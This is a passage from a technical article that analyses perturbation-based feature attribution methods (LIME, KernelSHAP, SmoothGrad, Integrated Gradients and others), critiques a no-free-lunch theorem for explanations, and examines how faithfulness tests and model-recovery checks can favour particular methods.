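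Yeh and colleagues designed two methods by changing only the perturbations. The first replaces the input with a noisy baseline, such as a black image plus Gaussian noise, to get a version of completeness that doesn't depend on one exact baseline. The noise also makes the inverse exist, so the attribution is unique.

But how the total is divided then depends on the noise. As the noise shrinks to zero, $\phi$ approaches the model's gradient at the baseline plus a correction, proportional to each feature's distance from the baseline, that brings the total to the right value. In the running example the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the attributions come entirely from the correction and approach (3.69, 8.31), the same arbitrary split the pseudo-inverse gives. With noise of width 1 they are about (2.57, 8.79). The method therefore describes the model near the baseline much more than near the input.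 That might suit someone who asks what a blank image would need to become a "6", but it is a poor guide to the effect of small changes in the actual picture.

Yeh and colleagues' other design, square removal, deletes random square patches of an image. They argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, since the neighboring pixels remain, and that trying every subset of pixels is impossible for a large image. Occlusion records one drop in the model's output for each position of its square, but square removal fits all the drops jointly, so overlapping squares together determine a value for each pixel.

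This works only if there are enough different squares. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels but only 361 positions for a 10 × 10 square, so squares of that one size can't determine all the pixel values. The experiments on digits used every size from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10, which avoids the problem.

Square removal had an infidelity of 0.46 on the digits, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the infidelities were 2.27 for Square removal and 5.78 for KernelSHAP. These results were nearly guaranteed because the test perturbations were also squares. When Yeh and colleagues tested with Shapley-weighted subsets instead, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

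Their experiment with people is more informative. They trained one model to classify birds and frogs from a picture and another to classify them from a caption beside it. Sixteen participants saw explanations and judged which half of the image the model used. They were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with the plain gradient. The perturbations for the lowest-infidelity explanation removed exactly the left or right half, so the designers had chosen a neighborhood that fit the participants' question. The result shows how much clearer an explanation can be when its perturbations match the question, but not that low infidelity helps people in general.

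### Fewer features: sparse SmoothGrad

A reader may want only the few features that matter most. As an example of a new design, Han and colleagues propose SparseSmoothGrad, which adds the number of nonzero weights to SmoothGrad's loss. They write that it has no closed-form solution and that one can use a sparse solver. For a linear surrogate, though, there is a simple solution. Let $m_i$ be the SmoothGrad value for feature $i$, and let $\lambda$ be the price of a nonzero weight. Up to a term that doesn't depend on $w$, the loss is

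$$\sum_i \Big[(m_i - w_i)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq 0]\Big].$$

The loss can be minimized separately for each feature. Setting $w_i = m_i$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and setting $w_i = 0$ adds $m_i^2$. The best surrogate therefore keeps the SmoothGrad value $m_i$ if $m_i^2 > \lambda$ and uses zero otherwise. In the running example at width 1, SmoothGrad gives (12, 5), so the best surrogate with $\lambda = 30$ has weights (12, 0).

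The solution also depends on the features' units. If $x_1$ were measured in hundredths of its current unit, its slope would fall from 12 to 0.12 and the method would drop it, even though the model would be the same. One should rescale the features before comparing their slopes with a single penalty.

The penalty also breaks the framework's condition on losses. For a linear model with nonzero weights, the exact surrogate has a positive loss because each weight adds to it. The fit can then drop a small but real weight from the surrogate. This may be what the reader wants, but the fit is no longer guaranteed to return a linear model unchanged.

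### A short explanation that matches the prediction

Squared error makes sparsity harder to achieve, because the best weight for one feature usually depends on which others are in the surrogate. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) address this problem and also require the surrogate to match the prediction. They give the example of a loan with an interest rate of 8%. In an explanation with two features, a low debt ratio might lower the rate by 3 points and a short credit history might raise it by 11, for a total of 8.

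In their method, the four choices are as follows. Every feature becomes a set of yes-or-no conditions, coded +1 and −1. The surrogate is linear with at most $k$ nonzero weights, including any constant, and must equal the model's output at the input being explained. Each perturbation that flips $h$ conditions has probability proportional to $e^{-ch}$, where a larger $c$ makes the neighborhood more local. Each condition therefore keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$, or 73% for $c = 1$. The loss is a quarter of the squared error, so its average is the rate of wrong answers when the surrogate and the model both output +1 or −1.

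The fit has a second purpose. Suppose an explanation for a loan approval names five conditions. The applicant would like to know how often someone who shares those five gets a different decision. Koriche and colleagues call the general version of this quantity relevance error: the average loss between $f(z)$ and $f(x_0)$ over perturbations $z$ that the surrogate can't distinguish from $x_0$. It is very hard to minimize directly, but they prove that

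$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-c})^k \times \text{the surrogate's average loss}.$$

A perturbation that keeps all $k$ conditions is indistinguishable from the input, and this happens with probability at least $(1+e^{-c})^{-k}$. On such perturbations the surrogate outputs $f(x_0)$, so its loss there is the loss that relevance error averages. The average loss over these perturbations is therefore at most $(1+e^{-c})^k$ times the average over the whole neighborhood. For five conditions and $c = 1$, the factor is about 4.8.

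Koriche and colleagues explained ten predictions of a neural network on each of 16 datasets, with five nonzero weights and 5,000 perturbations. LIME's surrogate failed to match the network's prediction in all 160 cases. Without having to match it, LIME sometimes had a lower average loss than their exact solver, such as 0.094 compared with 0.104 on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. But LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 datasets and equal on the other. On credit approvals, the relevance errors were 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the exact solver. Their faster approximate algorithm gave almost the same results as the exact solver in under 0.15 seconds, even with 1,652 conditions, where the exact solver ran out of time.

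They attribute LIME's higher relevance error to its failure to match the prediction, but that can't be the direct cause. Multiplying all of LIME's weights by one number would usually make the surrogate match the prediction without changing which perturbations are indistinguishable. Relevance error mostly depends on which conditions the surrogate includes. Requiring a match may improve that selection, but LIME also uses a different selection procedure, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the match from the effect of the procedure.

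Another weakness is that the neighborhood includes impossible inputs. The method splits a numerical feature such as income into four ranges, each with its own condition, and flips the conditions independently. With $c = 1$, exactly one of the four conditions is true in only about 40% of perturbations. In the rest, the applicant's income lies in several ranges at once or in none. Koriche and colleagues leave extending the method to whole features to future work.

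### Surrogates that bend

Another response to a poor linear fit is to use a nonlinear surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) use a sum of hinge functions, each zero on one side of a threshold and rising in a straight line on the other. They draw perturbations from a ball around the input and fit the hinges by squared error.

The HF-LIME paper compares its method with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but fits a linear surrogate. The comparison helps to separate the effect of the neighborhood from that of the surrogate. On five datasets, LEMON's root mean square error was 47% lower than LIME's on average, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The first difference comes largely from the neighborhood, and the test favors LEMON over LIME because it also used the ball. The second difference comes from the surrogate. For a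 random forest on the wine data with a width of 0.3, the errors were 0.118 for LIME, 0.051 for LEMON and 0.017 for HF-LIME.

A lower error doesn't guarantee a better attribution, because a feature with several hinges has no single weight. Shrestha and colleagues combine the coefficients of all hinges that involve the feature, even those inactive at the input. For $|x|$, the surrogate could be $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which fits perfectly. At $x = 1$ the slope is 1, but adding the two coefficients gives 2. Reporting the surrogate's slope at the input would avoid this, but would discard the bends that made the fit accurate.

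### Switching off training examples or parts of the model

The same approach can attribute a prediction to training examples or to internal components such as neurons, instead of to input features. Zhang and colleagues compare methods for all three.

A mask over training examples specifies which ones to train on. Datamodels, a method from 2022, trains a new model on each of many subsets and records each model's output for one test input. It then fits a linear function of the mask to those outputs, and each example's weight is its attribution. This is a fitted surrogate with masks as the neighborhood. Unlike masking an input feature, leaving out a training example requires no baseline to replace it.

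The regression uses only masks and outputs, so results about input features also apply to training examples. If either of two duplicate examples is enough for the model to get a test case right, removing one at a time gives both an attribution of zero, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the review. A linear fit over random halves of the training data gives each about 0.5. Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training examples, so KernelSHAP's weighted regression would also recover Data Shapley values.

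Each perturbation now requires a full training run. TRAK reduces the computation by estimating the datamodel in a transformed version of the problem that is easier to solve. Influence functions avoid retraining by using derivatives of the training loss to estimate the effect of removing an example, so they correspond to a gradient more than to a regression. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, which would take far too much computation to retrain on thousands of subsets.

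COAR is the counterpart of datamodels for a model's internal components. It disables sets of components, observes the output, and fits a score for each component so that the sum of the scores in a set predicts the effect of disabling that set. Because this surrogate is also linear, it ignores interactions between components, just as LIME ignores interactions between features.

Attribution patching computes its scores from a formula instead. It uses a clean run of the model and a corrupted run on an altered input. It approximates activation patching, a slower method that copies one component's value from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient in the corrupted run. Scoring all components takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

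We can illustrate this with the running example by treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the values of two components, with (2, 3) in the clean run and (1, 1) in the corrupted run. The output in the corrupted run is 1. Copying in $x_1 = 2$ raises it to 4, and copying in $x_2 = 3$ raises it to 3, so activation patching gives (3, 2). The gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1) and the differences are (1, 2), so attribution patching gives (2, 2). This is exact for $x_2$, because the function is linear in $x_2$, but too low for $x_1$.

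The formula is the limit of a regression, although it doesn't require running one. Fitting slopes on the line between the two runs, with all the perturbations close to the corrupted end, gives the same scores. Gradient × Input is the same limit at the other end of the line, with a baseline of zero. The equivalence holds for components that one can set independently, such as neurons in one layer. If one component feeds into another, changing the first also changes the second, and a single fit no longer describes both.

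Other methods, such as TracIn, have a looser resemblance. At each training step, TracIn multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the test input. Like Integrated Gradients, it adds up gradients along a path, but the path runs through the model's parameters and the method uses no surrogate. Zhang and colleagues describe such parallels as similarities in ideas rather than algorithms.

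They only hypothesize a general unification, in which data attribution approximates the model's weights as a function of the training examples and component attribution approximates its predictions as a function of the components. The account of component attribution describes COAR well, but the account of data attribution doesn't fit datamodels, which approximate the output for a single test input without using the weights.

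## The no-free-lunch theorem: what it proves and what it does not

A surrogate that fits a model well over one neighborhood can be badly wrong over another. In the running example, the gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes around (2, 3) but not the effect of removing a whole feature. Han and colleagues proved that for any surrogate, some neighborhood contains an input where the loss is at least a certain amount, which depends on how badly the whole class of surrogates fits the model. They named this theorem after the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning. Their result is correct apart from small gaps in the proof, but weaker than its name suggests.

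### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a distance between a model $f$ and a class of surrogates $\mathcal{G}$:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\; \ell(f, g, 0, x).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs. The zero means that the perturbation $x$ starts from the origin, so this is the loss at the input $x$ itself. Each surrogate in the class has a largest loss over $\mathcal{X}$, and the distance $d$ is the smallest of these largest losses.

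Now let $g^*$ be an explanation of $f$ around $x_0$, and suppose that its loss is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in a neighborhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$:

$$\max_{\xi_1 \sim \mathcal{Z}_1} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_1) \le \epsilon.$$

The theorem is that there is always another neighborhood $\mathcal{Z}_2$ with

$$\max_{\xi_2 \sim \mathcal{Z}_2} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_2) \ge d(f, \mathcal{G}).$$

In words, however well a surrogate fits one neighborhood, its loss reaches at least $d$ somewhere in another.

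To prove this, find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ where $g^*$ has its largest loss. Then let $\mathcal{Z}_2$ draw perturbed inputs uniformly from the straight line between $x_0$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$. Since the line includes $x_{\text{adv}}$,

$$\max_{\xi_2 \sim \mathcal{Z}_2} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_2) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g^*, 0, x) \ge \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, 0, x) = d(f, \mathcal{G}).$$

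The inequality holds because $g^*$ belongs to the class, so its largest loss can't be smaller than that of the best member.

Han and colleagues write that the proof makes no assumptions about the inputs and therefore covers discrete ones. But a line between two discrete inputs passes through invalid points, such as an applicant with 0.5 bankruptcies. Sampling only $x_0$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$, each with probability 1/2, avoids these points. The proof also requires that a worst input exist. For $x^2$ on all real numbers, the error of any straight line grows without limit, so there is no worst input and $d$ is infinite. Even then, some neighborhoods make the loss arbitrarily large.

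### A parabola and three lines

Take $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval [0, 2], with $x_0 = 1$, straight lines as surrogates and squared error as the loss. The tangent at 1 is $2x - 1$. It misses the parabola by $(x-1)^2$, so its loss is $(x-1)^4$. The table compares it with two other lines:

| Surrogate | Largest loss on [0.9, 1.1] | Largest loss on [1, 2] | Largest loss on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x - 1$ (the tangent) | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
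| $2x - 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $3x - 2.125$ | 0.055 | 0.016 | 4.5 |

The line $2x - 0.5$ is too low by 0.5 at both ends of [0, 2] and too high by 0.5 in the middle. Any change to its slope or constant makes at least one of these errors larger, so $d = 0.5^2 = 0.25$. The tangent's loss is largest at 0 and 2. If we choose 2, the proof's second neighborhood is [1, 2], where the tangent's largest loss is 1, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.25.

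But the tangent and the line $2x - 0.5$ have the same slope and differ only in the constant, which an attribution leaves out, so they give the same attribution. A large loss in the theorem therefore does not prove that the attribution is poor. Under gradient-matching loss, which ignores the constant, no line has a smaller worst loss on [0, 2] than the tangent.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof never uses the assumption that $g^*$ fits the first neighborhood well. $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in the conclusion, and the same argument works for $2x + 100$, a line that fits nowhere. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a trade-off between accuracy in one neighborhood and accuracy in another.

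The parabola does have such a trade-off, but showing it takes a separate calculation. Suppose a line stays within 0.01 of the parabola on [0.9, 1.1], as the tangent does. Its value is then at least 0.80 at $x = 0.9$ and at most 1.22 at $x = 1.1$, so its slope is at most 2.1. At $x = 2$ its value is at most $1.22 + 0.9 \times 2.1 = 3.11$, but the parabola is at 4. The squared error there is at least 0.79, compared with at most 0.016 anywhere on [1, 2] for the best line fitted only to that interval.

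The theorem also doesn't compare the surrogate with other surrogates on the second neighborhood. The loss may be high there because every surrogate in the class fits badly. In the running example, when masks switch the two features on and off, the function outputs 12 if both are present and 0 otherwise. LIME's surrogate for evenly weighted masks outputs 9 with both features, 3 with either one and −3 with neither, so it is off by 3 on every mask.

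The theorem holds here, but no linear surrogate has a smaller worst-case loss than LIME's. A linear surrogate's outputs on the full and empty masks have the same sum as its outputs on the other two masks. The function's sums are 12 and 0. The four errors must make up this difference of 12, so at least one of them is 3 or more in size, and the largest squared error is at least 9. LIME's loss is exactly 9 however one weights the masks, so the distance $d$ is 9. The largest loss is 36 for KernelSHAP's surrogate and 144 for occlusion's.

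Another gap is that the theorem is about the largest loss in a neighborhood, while all eight methods minimize the expected loss. On [1, 2], the neighborhood that the proof constructs, the tangent's average loss is 0.2. This is less than $d$, so the theorem's inequality fails for average loss.

Putting all the probability on $x_{\text{adv}}$ fixes this, because the average loss then equals the largest loss. Another linear surrogate then has zero loss, since some straight line passes through any single point. This gives a stronger theorem with an even shorter proof: if a linear surrogate is wrong anywhere, there is a neighborhood where its average loss is at least $d$ and another linear surrogate's is zero. But this neighborhood of $x_0$ consists of one input, which may be far from $x_0$.

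The theorem matters little to someone interested only in nearby inputs. If the slope of a one-dimensional model changes at a rate of at most $M$, the tangent's error at distance $r$ is at most $Mr^2/2$. For the parabola, $M = 2$, so within 0.1 of $x_0$ the error is at most 0.01 and the squared loss is at most 0.0001. Applying the theorem to that region alone would reduce $d$ from 0.25 to 0.000025. In a model with many features, $x_{\text{adv}}$ may also be an input that could never occur.

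When the model belongs to the surrogate class, $d$ is zero and the theorem only guarantees that the loss is not negative. Han and colleagues treat this case separately, as a test of whether a method recovers a model whose weights are known.

### The older theorems behind the name

The original no-free-lunch theorems are about averages. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes David Wolpert's 1996 result for learning algorithms that sort data into two classes. Wolpert averaged over every possible way of labeling the data. Whatever labels an algorithm has already seen, half of the remaining labelings give the next example one label and half give it the other, so every algorithm is right on unseen examples 50% of the time on average. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for optimization. All search methods perform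 equally well when averaged over all possible functions to optimize.

Some surrogates are worse than others over every neighborhood, and therefore over any average of neighborhoods. For example, the line $2x + 100$ has a higher loss than the tangent at every point of [0, 2].

Han and colleagues' theorem is closer to the version of the no-free-lunch theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gave in 2014. They proved that for every learning algorithm there is a task on which it will probably do poorly, even though another algorithm gets everything right. Han and colleagues' theorem has the same form, but it does not guarantee that another explanation method succeeds where the first does poorly.

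Goldblum and colleagues argue that such results have little bearing on practice because real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Real datasets have enough structure for a neural network to compress their labels, which is impossible for nearly all randomly labeled datasets. A single learner biased toward simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems. A similar objection applies to explanations. If a bank's customers ask only about changes of a few percent in income or debt, one surrogate may be accurate enough for all their questions, even if it fails for an applicant with ten times the income.

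### No best explanation without a neighborhood

Han and colleagues conclude from the theorem that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighborhood. This is right, but it follows from the simpler fact that different neighborhoods have different best fits. For example, the regression line for $x^2$ has a slope of 2 if the inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1.1] and 3 if they are uniform on [1, 2].

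One could instead choose the surrogate with the lowest worst-case loss over all inputs, the criterion that defines $d$. This would give a single surrogate, but for the parabola it is $2x - 0.5$, which outputs 1.5 at the input being explained, where the model outputs 1.

"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" (Han et al., 2022) adds that once the neighborhood is specified, the best explanation is the one its framework returns. But the loss and the surrogate class must be specified too, because squared error and gradient matching can give different slopes on the same neighborhood.

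Comparing neighborhoods can reveal something about the model. With the same baseline, the exact values of occlusion, LIME with a constant and KernelSHAP differ only if features interact. Similarly, if SmoothGrad's attributions change with the width of the noise, the model can't be linear. Sarpong and Commey cite Han and colleagues when they argue that choosing a method means choosing assumptions. They go further than Han and colleagues, and too far, when they write that a disagreement between methods with different baselines, paths or perturbations reflects those choices and not the model.

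### Zeroing features and adding noise

Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with experiments on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 rows and 20 features describing 193 countries between 2000 and 2015, and is used to predict life expectancy. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines with 24 features, and is used to predict whether an applicant will avoid falling 90 days behind on payments.

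For each dataset they trained three small neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. They also trained a linear regression for life expectancy and a logistic regression for credit. The credit networks were right 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the logistic regression.

They explained the predictions for 100 test points with seven of the eight methods, leaving out C-LIME. For each explanation, they changed the $k$ highest-ranked features and measured how far the prediction moved. A good ranking should cause a large movement. They also changed the $k$ lowest-ranked features, where a good ranking should cause a small one. The winners depended on the type of change:

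| Change to the selected features | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
| Gaussian noise added | SmoothGrad, gradients |

The pattern was consistent across both datasets, all the models and both ways of selecting features. Han and colleagues present it as an illustration of their theorem, but it has a simpler cause. In the linear model $4x_1 + 3x_2$ at (2, 3), setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 8 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 9. Adding noise of width 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by 3.2 on average, and adding it to $x_2$ changes the output by 2.4. A ranking by weight times value therefore does better when the test sets features to zero, and a ranking by weight alone does better when it adds noise. Yet $d$ is zero for this model, as it is for the linear regression in Han and colleagues' own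 tests, so the theorem has no content for either.

The results for Gradient × Input support the same conclusion. Its neighborhood is a tiny region next to the input, and setting a feature to zero usually moves the input far outside that region. If the best method were the one whose neighborhood matched the test, Gradient × Input should have done badly. It did well because it multiplies each slope by the feature's value.

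Testing whether the neighborhoods matter would first require converting all the attributions to the same units, by multiplying the gradient and SmoothGrad by the feature values before setting features to zero, and dividing the other attributions by those values before adding noise. Any remaining differences would be better evidence that the neighborhoods matter. Few differences may remain on the life-expectancy data, where the networks are barely more accurate than linear regression.

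### How a test can favor a method

Han and colleagues also conclude that the perturbations used in an evaluation determine how well each method appears to perform. This matters because researchers usually compare attribution methods with perturbation tests, which they call tests of faithfulness. Two especially common ones are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and adds up the model's outputs along the way, so a low total is good. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked first, so a high total is good.

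*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value used to replace removed features can determine which method is best, even for a linear model. Take $4x_1 + 3x_2$ at (2, 3), with zero as the replacement. Removing $x_2$ first gives outputs of 8 and then 0, which total 8, while removing $x_1$ first gives 9 and then 0, which total 9. For any linear model with this replacement, ranking features by weight times value gives the lowest total. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all produce this ranking, as does RISE, which averages the model's outputs over the random masks that keep a feature.

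They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when deletion adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but their proof has the direction wrong. This noise is positive on average, so adding it to the feature with the largest weight raises the output the most, while lower outputs score better under deletion. In the example, perturbing $x_1$ first gives average outputs of 19 and 20.5, and perturbing $x_2$ first gives 18.5 and 20.5, so the reverse of the gradient's ranking scores better. The claim is correct if the noise averages zero and the test measures the size of the change in output, as Han and colleagues did.

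Picard and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier, using 11 kinds of replacement, including plain colors, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion rankings were much steadier, but that is not necessarily good. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and about 80% of its score came from such images. The steady rankings may reflect how quickly each method restores something the network can recognize.

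*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings more consistent. When Picard and colleagues tried this on 12 methods with 10 replacements, the rankings still depended on the replacement.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, provide some evidence the other way. They scored three methods by the same difference on a ConvNeXt image classifier:

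| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between their scores vary. Integrated Gradients scores about half as much as RISE with noise and about four-fifths as much with blur. Methods with closer scores could easily swap ranks.

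Ra-NEM, their own method, is also an extreme case of fitting an explanation to its test. It is a neural network that ranks pixels, trained to maximize the insertion score directly, with noise, zeros or blur chosen at random as the replacement for each image. Their faithfulness tests use only kinds of replacement that were included in this training, so Ra-NEM's lead doesn't show how it would do on a new kind. The training doesn't guarantee a lead, either, since Ra-NEM came fifth on a different network, VGG16.

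Results for time series fit the pattern in the linear example. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compared five attribution methods on four datasets and two types of network. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, usually scored highest, while the plain gradient often scored near zero or below. But all six of the main perturbations replaced values, for example with zeros, local averages or random draws. None added small noise to the existing value, which is the change a gradient describes.

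The scores also varied with the predicted class. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one class. Replacing important values with zeros could then strengthen a prediction of that class, even if the attribution is right.

When an explanation scores worse on a test, it can be hard to tell whether the explanation is worse or matches the test less closely. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares standard explanations with versions designed to account for network protocols. The test replaces features with their average values and checks whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the model's score. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 in the protocol-aware version. LIME may have become less accurate, or its perturbations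 may have become less like the test's. The paper notes that the test result depends on the replacement procedure as well as the feature ranking.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of bias in tests on language models. Some tests remove more information for one method than for another, depending on how each method spreads its scores over the words, and this can penalize a method unfairly. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information.

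According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), perturbation tests mainly measure how similar a method is to the test. It notes that the creators of the M4 benchmark acknowledged that LIME works much like their test, which may skew the results. Yeh and colleagues' square-removal tests had the same problem.

Using several replacements makes it harder to pick one that favors a particular method. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-color and blurred replacements. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation can greatly alter its outcome, and recommends ranking methods across many settings. But black, average-color and blurred replacements all remove information from the image, so averaging over them still favors methods that measure the effect of removal.

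An evaluation should start from the change that the explanation is meant to describe. To find out which method best identifies the features that would help a loan applicant if they were slightly higher, one should test small increases and leave the other features alone. The comparison should also include a random ranking, because a test that can't distinguish an attribution from a random ranking is no basis for choosing between two attributions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) included random rankings when checking two existing tests for image classifiers. One test failed to separate random pixels from real attributions, and the other separated them clearly only for a vision transformer.

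## Testing a method on a model whose weights are known

A linear model's weights are known, so one can use it to check an attribution method without choosing a perturbation test. For example, one can see whether the method returns (5, −2) when explaining $5x_1 - 2x_2$. Han and colleagues call this model recovery and use it to guide their choice of method. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

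### What counts as recovery

The test applies when the black box belongs to the surrogate class. A method performs model recovery if, for some distribution of the type of noise it uses, the fitted surrogate equals the black box on every input, including those outside the neighborhood.

Han and colleagues reason that an explanation simplifies a model, so explaining a model that is already simple should recover the model itself. In this case, the distance $d$ in their no-free-lunch theorem is zero, which means that one surrogate can fit every neighborhood perfectly. If a method returns something else, its choice of neighborhood can't explain the error.

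For the same reason, the test does not help us choose a neighborhood. SmoothGrad returns (5, −2) whether the noise has width 0.1 or 3, but for the running example those widths gave (12, 4.01) and (12, 13).

### Weights or products

The model $5x_1 - 2x_2$ outputs 4 at (2, 3). Its gradient is (5, −2) everywhere, so the gradient method and SmoothGrad both return (5, −2). C-LIME does too, because the outputs it fits lie exactly on a plane.

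Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input multiply those slopes by the input (2, 3) and return (10, −6). Occlusion, LIME with a constant term and KernelSHAP get the same numbers by masking features. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 6.

The two answers differ more when a feature is zero or negative:

| Input | Output | Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | The other five methods |
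|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 4 | (5, −2) | (10, −6) |
| (0, 3) | −6 | (5, −2) | (0, −6) |
| (−2, 3) | −16 | (5, −2) | (−10, −6) |

At (0, 3), the five methods give $x_1$ an attribution of 0, although raising it by 1 would raise the output by 5. At (−2, 3), they give it −10. This is correct in that the output is 10 lower than it would be with $x_1$ at zero, but a reader could easily take the minus sign to mean that raising $x_1$ lowers the output, which is false. Negative feature values are common in practice because subtracting the mean from a feature makes many of its values negative.

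### How the feature's value gets into the fit

The framework compares the model with the surrogate at the perturbed input, $g(x_\xi)$. For the five methods that scale or mask, the derivations by Han and colleagues use the surrogate at the noise, $g(\xi)$. With masks, the loss is

$$\big(f(x_0 \odot \xi) - g(\xi)\big)^2.$$

At (2, 3), $f(x_0 \odot \xi)$ is $10\xi_1 - 6\xi_2$, so the weights (10, −6) fit perfectly.

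This loss breaks the framework's rule that a loss must average zero exactly when $f(x_\xi)$ and $g(x_\xi)$ agree on every perturbation. The weights (10, −6) have a loss of zero, yet $10x_1 - 6x_2$ outputs 2 at (2, 3), where the model outputs 4. An exact copy of the model, with weights (5, −2), has an average loss of 10.5 over the four masks. As written, the definition meant to unite the eight methods excludes five of them. Han and colleagues identify $g(\xi)$ as the reason these methods don't recover the model but don't mention that the loss breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues list the condition on the loss as a difference between the framework and LIME, but also count LIME as an instance of the framework.

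C-LIME has a milder version of the problem. Its published derivation also uses $g(\xi)$ without a constant term. The weights are still correct because C-LIME adds its noise to the input, but the average loss can't fall below 16, the square of the model's output at (2, 3). Fitting a constant as well brings the loss to zero.

Han and colleagues' remedy is to replace $g(\xi)$ with $g(x_\xi)$. For Integrated Gradients, with one draw of $\alpha$ shared by all features, the loss becomes

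$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\,\big\lVert x_0 \odot \big(\nabla f(\alpha x_0) - w\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

and the best $w$ is the average gradient along the line, without the final multiplication by the input. Gradient × Input turns into the plain gradient. For masks, the change divides each attribution by the feature's value. All five methods then return (5, −2) for the linear model. In the running example, the change has these effects:

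| Method | Original loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (8, 4) | (4, 1.33) |
| Gradient × Input | (24, 12) | (12, 4) |
| KernelSHAP | (6, 6) | (3, 2) |
| Occlusion | (12, 12) | (6, 4) |

The remedy has an exception when a feature is zero, which Han and colleagues don't mention. The factor $x_0$ then removes the feature's weight from the loss, so every weight fits equally well. At (0, 3), the formula for the average gradient still gives $x_1$ its weight of 5, but minimizing the loss could give any weight. Masking can't recover this weight either, because replacing zero with zero doesn't change the input.

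### Failure, or an answer in other units

Someone who wants a small copy of the model has reason to count the products (10, −6) as a failure, because they describe only one input, while the weights (5, −2) predict the output at any input.

For images, multiplying the slopes by the input also copies the picture into the explanation. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the heat map even if the slopes have none. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the top. After several blocks were random, the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input still showed the outline of a bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. Integrated Gradients maps still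 followed the input when they included the multiplication, but looked almost random without it.

The case for the products is that they answer a different question. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second. The products, \$105,000 and \$10,000, show that most of the final capital comes from the first. (The paper misprints the smaller product as \$1,000.)

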